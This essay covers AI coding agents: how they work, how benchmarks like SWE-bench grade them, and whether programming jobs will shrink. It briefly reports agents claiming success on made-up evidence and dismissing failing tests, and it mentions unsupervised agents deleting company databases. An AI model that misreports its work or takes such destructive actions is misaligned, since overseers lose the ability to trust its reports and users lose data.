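# How far AI coding agents can carry software work, and what that means for programmers

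## What coding agents do and how their work is tested

A coding agent is a program that carries out programming tasks with little human help. It uses a language model, which developers train on a large body of text and code to produce more of both. The agent runs the model in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, edit them, run commands and react to the results. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, add features, write tests and sometimes build whole programs from a written request. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

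How much of this work agents can do matters to everyone who writes software for a living. One view is that programming will shrink to a small, specialist craft, practiced only where machine-written code is unwanted or not good enough. The other is that employers will still need many programmers, because demand for software grows as it gets cheaper and because writing code is only part of the job.

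The first AI tools that programmers used widely were a form of autocomplete, which suggested the next few lines of the file on the screen. Chatbots could write longer pieces of code on request, but the programmer still had to paste the code in and find out whether it worked. An agent can work with the whole project, a difference that Anthropic stresses in its product documentation, *How Claude Code works*. People now give agents much bigger jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about 81 per cent of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request for work that would take a person more than half an hour, and 26 per cent had made one for more than eight hours of work. A language model estimated those times, so they are rough, and the percentages reflect what people asked for, whether or not the agent delivered it. In December 2026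 the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Google's model third behind the other two in "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon" (November 2026). Close studies of how agents behave take months, so most of them describe older models.

### One bug report, start to finish

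Pylint is a free tool that checks Python code for likely mistakes. It also flags comments that begin with a tag such as FIXME, which programmers leave as reminders, and users can add their own tags. One user reported that a tag made up entirely of punctuation, such as "???", had no effect. Programmers call a written bug report or feature request an issue. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave this issue to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and published every step it took.

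The agent began by reproducing the bug. It created a file with two comments, one tagged YES and the other ???, ran pylint on it, and got one warning instead of two. It then looked for the responsible code in the repository, which holds the project's code and its full history of changes. It searched for the relevant option, "--notes", and got an error because the search program treated the dashes as the start of one of its own options. A nearly identical search gave the same error. The agent then searched for "notes" without the dashes and found 24 matches in 11 files. Nine were in one file, so it opened that file.

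The pattern that pylint uses to recognise a tag was about 120 lines down. It ended with a word boundary, which matches only where a letter, digit or underscore meets another kind of character, so it could never match between a question mark and a colon. The agent guessed that the boundary was the cause, and changed the pattern to accept a tag followed by the end of the line or by any character other than a letter, digit or underscore. It ran pylint again on its two comments, got both warnings, deleted the test file and submitted the change.

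Here the first edit worked. Often it does not, and the agent then reads the error message, revises its guess, edits again and reruns the tests, until they pass or the budget runs out. In everyday use, the agent's work then goes to the project as a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, merges the pull request or sends it back.

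A careful reviewer might have asked for changes to the agent's fix. The maintainers' fix recognises a tag only if a colon, a space or the end of the text comes next. The agent's version allows any punctuation there, so a comment that opened with four question marks would trigger it by accident. The agent also never ran pylint's existing tests. Its change passed the tests that graded it, but Yang and colleagues point out that it may have side effects those tests do not detect.

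### The loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"), gives it tools, manages its memory and controls when it has to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex. The harness combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a request to use a tool, such as running a command, or a message to the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request. So the model usually determines when the work is finished, unless it reaches a limit on time or money first.

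The prompt gets longer with every cycle, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin notes that a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool requests, enough to fill the window. Once the record passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Claude Code does much the same, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost in the process. This risk mostly affects long tasks.

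The choice of harness changes results considerably. Yang and colleagues built one for language models, with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search command that asks for a narrower query when it finds too much, and an editor that rejects changes with broken syntax. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 per cent of 300 test issues with this harness and 11 per cent with only a plain command line. The effect persisted with better models. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three harnesses on a set of command-line tasks, and GPT-5 passed 34 per cent with one and 45 per cent with another. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, even when the headline mentions only the model.

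### How hidden tests grade the work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for coding agents with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. For each one, they ran the new tests on the repository before and after applying the human fix, and discarded the task unless at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

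The agent receives the frozen repository and the text of the issue. It does not see the human fix or the tests that will decide its grade, and for that reason people call them hidden tests. Once the agent has submitted its changes, a program applies them to the repository and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the agent solved the problem in the issue.
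- Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix. They check whether the agent broke something that used to work.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a submission counts only if it passes both groups of tests. The solve rate is the share of submissions that do.

Most of the difficulty in a SWE-bench task is in finding the few lines to change and changing them without breaking the rest of the code. The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, while the human fix adds or removes about 33 lines. A median of 51 additional tests per task check that existing behaviour still works.

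Hidden tests work well when the issue makes clear what a correct answer is. In one case from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a function crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on that expression and checks the result, so any correct fix will pass. The issue left the correct answer open in a case from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user had noticed that a setting called "copy" did nothing and asked whether they were missing something. The hidden test requires the software to warn users that the setting is being phased out, in the exact words that the project's contributors chose in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent could hardly pass except by luck or by having seen the answer in training. Because of cases like this, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks, and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

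Bad work can also pass the tests. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the grader runs only the test files that the human fix changed, so it can miss damage elsewhere in the project. Tests also don't check how the code is written. In another of Yang and colleagues' runs, on the requests web library, the agent's fix passed the tests even though it added conversion code that duplicated an existing function in the project.

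Even so, hidden tests have a large advantage over the agent's own account of its work because the agent did not write them. Researchers have since extended the method well beyond Python bug fixes. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists benchmarks for Java and other languages, issues that include images, new features and longer pieces of work. Terminal-Bench, the source of the tasks that Zhao and colleagues used, gives the agent a command-line task and tests only the computer's final state.

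### What "reasoning" can mean for a coding agent

People who disagree about coding agents often end up disagreeing about whether agents reason. In software work, reasoning can mean four things that anyone can check in the record of a run: whether the agent finds the relevant code, foresees what a change will break, notices evidence of its own errors, and judges correctly whether the work is done. Whether any of this is reasoning in a deeper sense is a separate question, and the outlook for programmers does not depend on the answer.

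A solve rate shows little of this because it records only whether the agent succeeded, not how it got there. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) and several other recent papers try to examine the agents' behaviour by analysing the logs. In the studies that *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reviews, more of the agents' activity went into moving around the repository than writing the fix, and locating the bug was the main bottleneck. In one failed run reported by Yang and colleagues, the agent reproduced a bug in sympy, eventually found the right part of a 3,389-line file, and then scrolled through the file until its four-dollar budget ran out.

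Whether an agent foresaw the damage a change could cause is harder to observe. Pass-to-pass tests catch some cases where it did not, but they would miss others, such as the pylint fix.

There is better evidence on whether agents notice their errors. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs by seven models on 89 tasks, and two people checked every label given to a failed run. The models date from 2025, so the rates are out of date, but the kinds of failure are still worth knowing. The error that caused a run to fail came early, at a median of step 7 in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In 58 per cent of failures the agent already had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, and in 33 per cent it lacked the knowledge or skill. The most common single cause was an unchecked assumption. In one run, the agent's command to move into the project's folder failed without printing anything.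 The agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared 21 steps later.

Agents made at least one error and recovered in 71 per cent of the successful runs. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents acted on at least one such sign while there was still time in 92 per cent of successful runs, against 37 per cent of failed runs. Some of that gap may come from the way of counting, since the typical failed run had only one step between its deciding error and the point after which it never recovered.

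In 26 per cent of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. *FeatureArc* (2026), a newer benchmark, classifies in more detail how agents judge that their work is done. Its labels record the strongest check the agent ran before stopping and whether it dismissed a failing test as unrelated to its change. If it did, another label records whether the agent had tested that claim.

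### The rest of a software engineer's job

Writing code is one step in the middle of a longer process. According to *Software Developers*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics profile last revised in 2019, developers start by asking how the customer plans to use the software. They work out what it must do and how fast and secure it has to be, design the parts and how they fit together, and return to the design if testers find the result too hard to use. After release, they maintain and upgrade it. People also have to review each change before it goes in and repair the system when it breaks in use.

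The share of the week that developers spend coding depends heavily on what counts as coding. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 developers at Microsoft in mid-2024 and split their work into sixteen activities. Coding took about 11 per cent of the week, meetings and communication 12, debugging 9, design 6 and code review 5. The survey covered a single company, which was in the middle of a push on security, and only 8 per cent of those invited replied. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two larger surveys that put coding at 16 per cent, and research that puts it above 60 per cent when related work is included, such as debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study of 21 developers, found that writing code, debugging and running tests together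 took 53 per cent of the week.

The broad count is more useful for judging agents. Autocomplete helps with typing, but an agent that runs the loop in the pylint example also debugs and tests, so the 11 per cent figure understates how much of the job it can reach. The benchmarks leave out much of the rest of the job. Brand and Denain report that 87 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, and the screening removed issues with unclear requirements. Before an agent gets such a task, somebody has noticed and described the fault, and a maintainer has agreed that it needs fixing. In the scikit-learn case, the code was easy, but someone still had to decide whether to fix the setting that did nothing or remove it.

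## The case that programming will shrink to a specialist craft

In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Matt Welsh published an essay called "The End of Programming". He compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for a meteor and predicted that AI systems would replace most hand-written software, according to *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* in Communications of the ACM. That May he gave a talk, *Large language models and the end of programming* (2023), in which one slide gave dates in the style of a gravestone: "Slide rule 1859-1975" and "Computer science 1959-2030". He thought programming would become more like electrical engineering, which most computer users never need to learn, and survive in "some very specialized occupations". Everyone else would describe the software they wanted to an AI in plain language.

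Leaders at AI companies now make similar forecasts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he expects "90% less demand" for software engineers, though he gave no date. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the same month that the title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of 2026 (Munis, *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*, 2026). He compared engineers to the scribes who copied books before the printing press. Both men's company sells coding agents, and Welsh was running a start-up that sold tools for building on language models when he made his forecast. All three therefore had a commercial interest in what they predicted, though they also see early what the newest models can do.

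### The argument in four premises

None of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, what they say comes to this:

1. Agents will come to do nearly all coding tasks.
2. Agents will cost far less than programmers.
3. Specifying what software should do, and checking that it does it, will also pass to machines or to a few people.
4. Demand for software will not grow enough to make up for the lost work.

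The number of programmers employers need is proportional to the amount of software people want multiplied by the human time each piece takes. If agents cut that time to a tenth and people want the same amount of software as before, employers need 90 per cent fewer programmers. If people want three times as much software, the time per piece has to fall to a thirtieth for the same reduction. If they want ten times as much and the time falls to a tenth, employers need as many programmers as before.

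**Nearly all coding tasks.** Amodei told Patel that agents would probably handle coding from end to end within one or two years. He is confident because a machine can check the results of coding. The blogger and programmer Simon Willison makes a related point in a New York Times Magazine article, which he discusses in *Coding After Coders* (2026). A programmer can make an agent run its code to see if it works, he says, while a lawyer has no automatic way to check a legal brief for invented material. Recent progress also supports Amodei. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Code succeeded on 76 per cent of its staff's most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed. The best objection comes from Cherny, who told Platformer in May 2026 (*Claude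 Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*) that coding is solved only "for the kinds of coding that I do", on small and fairly new codebases, and that the models still make mistakes on large, complicated ones such as NASA's.

**Far lower cost.** Welsh's talk contains the best-known version of this calculation. He put a software engineer's salary at $220,000 and benefits, taxes and office perks at another $92,000, which comes to $1,200 a day over 260 working days. Companies that run language models charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Welsh assumed that an engineer adds 100 lines of code a day, that a line takes ten tokens, and that a thousand GPT-3 tokens cost 2 cents. He gave the total as 12 cents a day, though his numbers multiply out to 2 cents. Even at 12 cents, the engineer costs ten thousand times as much. The writer and technologist Anil Dash uses the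 same ratio in *What do coders do after AI?* (2026), and adds that at such prices a company can afford to throw away a lot of bad code.

Welsh's estimate of 12 cents covers only the finished lines. It leaves out everything an agent reads, tries and discards, as well as the person who checks the result. The failed run on the sympy bug alone cost four dollars. Cherny told Platformer that he has hundreds of agents running every night, sometimes thousands, for five to twenty hours, which costs far more than that. But four dollars is still a three-hundredth of Welsh's figure for an engineer's day, so the premise could hold even if his estimate is far too low, at least for tasks that agents finish without much help.

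In 2023 Welsh said the software team of the future would still have two people, a product manager to decide what to build and a reviewer to read the AI's code. At the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series in March 2025, Amodei said programmers would still have to specify what an app is for, make the main design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design is secure. He said AI makes programmers more productive while such tasks remain, but he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

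Some evidence from inside Anthropic supports this case. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code, and Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company also tested judgement, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step, which a copy of Claude that had been shown how the session ended compared with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher did badly, the test can't show that models have better judgement than researchers in general, though it can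 show that they are improving. Anthropic still reports large gaps in models' ability to choose goals. In earlier interviews, Anthropic engineers said they handed over work they could easily check and kept most decisions of design and taste, but that boundary was moving as models improved.

The premise could also hold because fewer people do the specifying. In *Coding Is Dead (…But It Still Smells Funny)*, Adam Tornhill, a programmer of more than 30 years who stopped coding by hand in October 2025, expects the product manager, the architect and the technical lead to become one person, on one salary. Evidence from ordinary companies that adopted agents counts against all this. Chen and Stratton, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), found across 718 firms that code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so checking has so far become more work for people.

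The case depends most on the premise that demand for software will grow too little to offset the work that agents take over, and its proponents say least about that premise. Welsh's slides contain no estimate of how much more software people would want. Amodei gave Patel no calculation for his 90 per cent figure, and referred to one of his own essays, which discusses farming. Cherny expects some companies to need fewer engineers and others many more, and he predicts that within three years a hundred times as many people will write code or direct agents that do.

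Welsh and Cherny imply a stronger version of the premise, in which demand for software could grow enormously without creating much work for programmers, because other people would make the software themselves. Welsh said that most people who build software in future "will not be programming". On Cherny's team, the designer, the product manager and a manager who had not coded for 15 years already ship code. The winners of a recent Claude Code competition included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter. Dash thinks the programmers most at risk are the large group who write standard business code, since bosses can have lower-paid product staff direct agents to write it.

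The best objection is that cheaper tools have so far led people to build more ambitious software, which is why Tornhill bets on more work for developers. Tim O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* also describes earlier changes, such as the move from machine code to higher-level languages, as the end of one way of programming and the start of another. Work for weavers likewise depended a lot on how much more cloth people bought once machines had made it cheap.

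### Three things "craft" can mean

People on both sides of this debate say that programming is becoming a craft, and they often mean different things by it.

Some who call programming a craft mean a pastime. Contentstack's *Code is craft now, not labor*, a post on a software company's developer blog, compares coding by hand to knitting. A scarf costs twelve euros in a shop, yet millions of people spend forty hours knitting one because they enjoy it. A member of Cherny's team already writes C++, a demanding older language, by hand at weekends for fun. Hand-written code might also sell as a luxury, like handmade furniture, but it is hard to see who would pay for it, since the buyer of an app never looks at the code. The post also cautions that anyone can learn basic stitches in an afternoon, whereas many good programmers discovered they liked coding because a job required it, and that route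 may close.

Others, including Welsh, mean a small group of experts who maintain the systems that agents can't handle. The group's size would depend on how much of the world's software is that difficult. Tornhill thinks most of the code that companies run is inconsistent, short of tests, and full of odd cases that even people struggle to follow. If he is right and agents don't learn to cope with such code, there would be many of these experts.

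The third meaning is good judgement. In *Is the craft dead?* (2026), Scott Hanselman, who works at Microsoft and has programmed professionally for 35 years, contrasts his father's handmade bows and arrows with IKEA furniture. He concludes that programmers will lose the typing but will still have to put the pieces together into something that works, as interior designers do. He also expects plenty of work cleaning up bad AI code.

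If programming becomes a pastime, it will employ almost nobody, and if it becomes the work of a small body of experts, it will employ few. If the remaining craft is judgement, everyone who directs agents will need it, and that could be a hundred thousand people or a hundred million. The Contentstack post shifts between these meanings. Its title and its comparison with knitting suggest a trade that has stopped being work, but its author says that programming is not dying and that beginners should certainly still learn to code. Cherny's comparison with scribes is similarly unclear. In his account, printing freed scribes from copying so that they could spend more time on bookbinding and illustration, so they are an odd example of an occupation that disappeared.

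### How the dated forecasts turned out

Amodei made the most famous forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He thought AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code in three to six months, a period that ended in September 2025, and said that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

For the industry as a whole, his forecast was far off. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade it that autumn, and the chatbot gave it an F. It estimated from surveys that AI produced about 40 per cent of all code and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but better sources give similar figures. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that 1,149 technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted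 42 per cent of their code in 2025. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports a share of 47 per cent in 2026, from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. These are people's own estimates, and managers can distort them. Some engineers told NPR that they felt pressure to make up work that seemed to use AI (Michigan Public, 2025).

In October 2025 Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said that it held on many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of the code Anthropic merged on average, and 90 per cent on a minority of teams. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees, and the share would be higher if it included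 small scripts that people run once and discard. Redwood Research guessed that the share would reach 90 per cent nine to fifteen months after the original forecast.

That forecast was closer. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast, which suggests the share had not reached 90. According to TechSpot, its finance chief said "90%-plus" on a podcast, but the published figure comes with a definition. Google's chief executive put the share of new code written by AI at 75 per cent in April 2026, up from 50 the previous autumn. So Amodei was right about the direction at the leading AI companies but too early by most of a year or more, and most of the industry was still far behind.

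None of this shows how many programmers employers need, as Amodei himself says. He described a series of steps to Patel: AI writes 90 per cent of the lines, then all of them, then does 90 per cent of an engineer's tasks from end to end, then all of today's tasks, and only after that does demand for engineers fall by 90 per cent. He called the first step "a very weak criterion". Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions, have long written all the lines that computers actually run. In October 2025 Amodei had said that with Claude writing 90 per cent of the code "you need just as many software engineers", and perhaps more, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

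In February 2026, Cherny predicted that by the end of this month many other companies would have Claude write all their code and the title "software engineer" would start to go away. In May, he asked a couple of hundred founders at the start-up investor Y Combinator, and half said that AI already wrote all their code, but he described these as the most cutting-edge start-ups, usually of a few people each. The prediction about the title is hard to score because he didn't specify how many employers would have to drop it. Anthropic still referred to its staff as engineers in June, and Cherny said in May that his team was hiring good engineers as fast as it could.

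The remaining forecasts extend further ahead. Amodei's forecast that AI will handle coding from end to end within one or two years falls due between February 2027 and February 2028. Welsh puts the end of computer science at 2030, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, projected in 2025 or earlier that AI would generate 95 per cent of all code within five years. Amodei's forecast of a 90 per cent fall in demand for engineers, which bears most directly on jobs, is the only one here without a date.

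## The case that programmers will still be needed in large numbers

Many people who expect programming jobs to last accept most of what Amodei and Cherny say about code. Ian Cooper, in *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming*, thinks it would be foolish to deny that agents will write most code from 2026 on. They disagree with Amodei and Cherny about how much work will be left for people after that.

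Some argue that agents lack the understanding of a whole system needed to maintain it. Others say that even with a perfect agent, people would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. A third argument is that cheaper software makes people want so much more of it that employers will need as many programmers as before. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject another. Laurie Voss, in *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), assumes that agents will also take over reviewing, testing and releasing code, but still expects no glut of software developers over the next ten years, arguing that people's need for software has no upper limit.

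### What programmers know that the code doesn't record

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up as they work, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that people have a theory of an activity if they can do it well, explain it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program know which part of the world each piece of it deals with and why they wrote it that way, and they can see where a requested change belongs.

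Naur described a group of programmers who had written a compiler that worked very well, and a second group that set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the full code, long design notes, and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had, which the notes discussed at length. The first group spotted these at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other people later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

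The other case was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time for years, and they relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly got stuck on problems the first group could solve easily.

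Naur drew the very strong conclusion from these anecdotes that nobody could write the theory down even if they tried. To fit a new demand into a program, a programmer has to notice that it resembles something the program already does. Naur thought people recognise such resemblances as they recognise a face or a tune, without rules they could state. He argued that a program therefore "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running, and that rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advised new teams to throw the old code away and start again. He also concluded that employers can't treat programmers as replaceable parts and should give them permanent positions, with the status of engineers or lawyers.

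An agent is in the newcomers' position every time it starts, because it has the repository and whatever notes people have left for it but no memory of working on the program. The blogger Sean Goedecke makes this comparison and calls it "kind of a minor miracle" that agents work as well as they do.

Cooper gives an example from Brighter, a mature software framework he works on. Its users often get the configuration wrong, so he had an agent design a tool to check it. The agent missed that configuration happens at several levels, and Cooper explained them. It then planned to describe Brighter's processing pipelines without using the code that already builds them, which is the kind of mistake Naur's second group made. A later draft had two separate ways of checking rules, one of which was already in the project. Cooper corrected each of these mistakes and still found the exchange faster than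 writing the design by hand, but he thinks the code would have been harder to maintain if he had accepted the drafts. He concludes that agents can take over coding, by which he means turning a design into working instructions, but he leaves the design itself to people.

Other writers reject Naur's premise. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) claims that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be stored outside anyone's head, mostly in the code, where people can at least inspect and run it. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, treats even the code as disposable. He wrote a 926-word specification of a coding agent, and an agent built from that specification then used the same text to build a working version of itself. If rebuilding is that easy, Naur's advice to start again is no longer drastic. But hardly any business system can be specified in 926 words, and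 somebody has to know what a ten-year-old payroll program does before they can specify its replacement.

A harder case for Naur's side is a million-line program that AI wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and that now runs on millions of developers' machines. The programmer Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), concedes that the AI was translating an existing program into another language and could compare its work with the original. But he thinks people who dwell on that underrate the result, because it suggests that AI can keep improving a complex program as long as someone provides a way to verify the program and gives the AI proper direction.

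Progress in AI could weaken this argument for programmers more easily than the others. Cooper allows that better memory might one day let agents build and keep a theory of a program, and Goedecke expects the next big advance in coding agents to be along those lines. Agents can also already recover a good deal from the text. The agent that fixed pylint found the right line from the bug report and the code, though its fix was looser than the maintainers'.

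Programmers who let an agent write the code may not acquire the theory Naur describes either. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website, some with an agent that edited their code and some with a chatbot that made them write it themselves. The students with the agent were more productive but understood their code less well. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), Balepur and colleagues found that the early lead people gained from using an agent largely disappeared when they had to extend the code without one. If Naur is right, a company that wants to keep its software maintainable has to pay people to understand it, even when they could ship faster without understanding it.

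### Essential and accidental difficulty

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks made the other classic argument that software will stay hard to build. He separated essential difficulties, which lie in the nature of software, from accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. The essence of a program is its structure of interlocking concepts, such as its data and the relationships among them. Writing that structure in a particular language is an accidental difficulty, and so is waiting for a slow computer. Brooks thought the big past gains in productivity had come from removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages, for instance, had made programmers at least five times as productive by most estimates.

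Brooks expected no single invention to bring a tenfold gain within a decade. If accidental difficulties take up a share *a* of all the work, a tool that removes them completely makes the work go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore needs *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was. In the Microsoft survey, coding took about 11 per cent of the week, so instant coding would speed developers up by about 12 per cent. If writing, debugging and testing together take 53 per cent, as the field study of 21 developers found, removing all three would roughly double their speed. If demand stays the same, Amodei's forecast requires a 90 per cent fall in the human time that software takes, which is out of reach unless agents also do essential work.

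Brooks doubted that AI would help much, because the hard part of building software is "deciding what to say, not saying it". Even a mathematical proof that a program is correct shows only that it meets its specification, and getting the specification right is the hardest part. He wrote that clients usually don't know what they want and can't state it exactly until they have tried some versions of the software.

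However, the AI that Brooks had in mind worked from rules supplied by human experts, while today's agents propose and test designs, both of which he counted as essential work. He also recommended quick prototypes as one remedy for essential difficulty, because they help clients find out what they want, and agents can build prototypes very cheaply. So agents can do a larger share of the work than his division suggests. His point about clients still holds, but someone who can get a new version in minutes may not need a programmer's help to discover what they want.

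### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument, based partly on Brooks's essay, in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026). They divide software work into three layers: deciding (framing the problem, specifying the software and planning), executing (design and implementation) and delivering (testing, verification, integration and maintenance). Engineers move back and forth among the layers during a project, and every layer requires a deep understanding of the code and of the business it serves. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI has already removed most of the time spent on executing, but that deciding and delivering take about as long as before. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases.

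Cooper's case for programmers would weaken if agents learned to hold a theory of a program. Narayanan and Kapoor say theirs would hold even if agents executed perfectly. They argue that deciding will still need people because once a company can hand a decision to AI, its competitors can too, and the decision stops being an advantage. People then move up to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex. Delivering will also need people, they argue, because somebody has to be accountable for what a company ships. Agents are too unreliable today for any team to ship critical code that nobody understands. If that changes, society can still choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, and liability rules already do much of this.

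The blogger theahura (2026) takes the opposing view in *AI is not a normal technology*, having yet to hear any reason why AI couldn't do a given human task, "including manage other AIs". To automate a task, companies can pay people to let them record it, then train the next model on the recordings. Anthropic's test of models' next steps against its own researchers' wrong turns supports this view, since the models' choices improved within months. *The End of Code Review* (2026) maintains in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection, and Voss expects agents to take over review soon. Voss rates deciding what to build as only "possibly safe", partly because nobody seems to have tried using an agent for it, though that is weak evidence that an agent would fail.

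theahura's answer works well against the argument about deciding. If an AI can make the harder decisions too, moving up to them doesn't help. It has less force on accountability, because Narayanan and Kapoor are claiming there that people won't hand over responsibility, even to an AI that could handle it. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan making the distinction himself. Narayanan grants that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough for it "to even be legible as a task". People will keep the work that lacks a specification, and he thinks they are unlikely to hand it over because of "unknown unknowns". That is a prediction about caution, and caution costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the stories of unsupervised agents deleting company databases as rare lapses that teach everyone a lesson, but they admit that nobody has good data on how often companies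 leave agents unsupervised on high-stakes work.

In a keynote a month later, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, though he doesn't believe any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Even if people stay in charge, the argument doesn't show how many of them employers will need. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator who supervises while the machine does the heavy lifting, but a building site needs only one operator for each crane. Welsh's team of a product manager and a code reviewer also keeps people at the start and end of the work. His forecast differs from theirs mostly in how much software such teams will have to produce.

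### Demand for software

O'Reilly argues from the history of computing. Every maker of personal computers needed engineers to write the low-level code that ran modems and printers, until Windows supplied it. Later the web let people with hardly any training build simple applications. Each change made some skills obsolete, but each time the number of programmers grew, because cheaper software found more buyers and successful products became more complicated. He then supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive while the opportunities for useful software grow twentyfold, in which case the world would need twice as many programmers. Amodei's side gets a 90 per cent fall from the same calculation with a different number for demand, and O'Reilly's twentyfold growth is also an assumption.

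Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many programmers may still be needed because the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold and shows no sign of a ceiling. Farm employment, by contrast, collapsed after mechanisation because people can eat only so much. A modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Voss points to the websites of dentists and government departments, which are bad because the people who need them can't afford better ones. Brooks noticed the same effect of price in 1986. In 1960, the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. Buyers of $50,000 office machines couldn't, so they changed their payroll procedures to suit a standard package. If agents make custom software affordable again, a great many customers may return to buying it.

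The argument that falling prices will create a boom in demand is in tension with the one about bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that making execution instant and perfect would be only "a small change from the status quo". If so, software won't get much cheaper to deliver, and falling prices won't increase demand very much. Both arguments can hold for small tools that people build for their own use, since these need little deciding or checking, but building them doesn't obviously create jobs. Together, the two arguments make steady employment more plausible than rapid growth.

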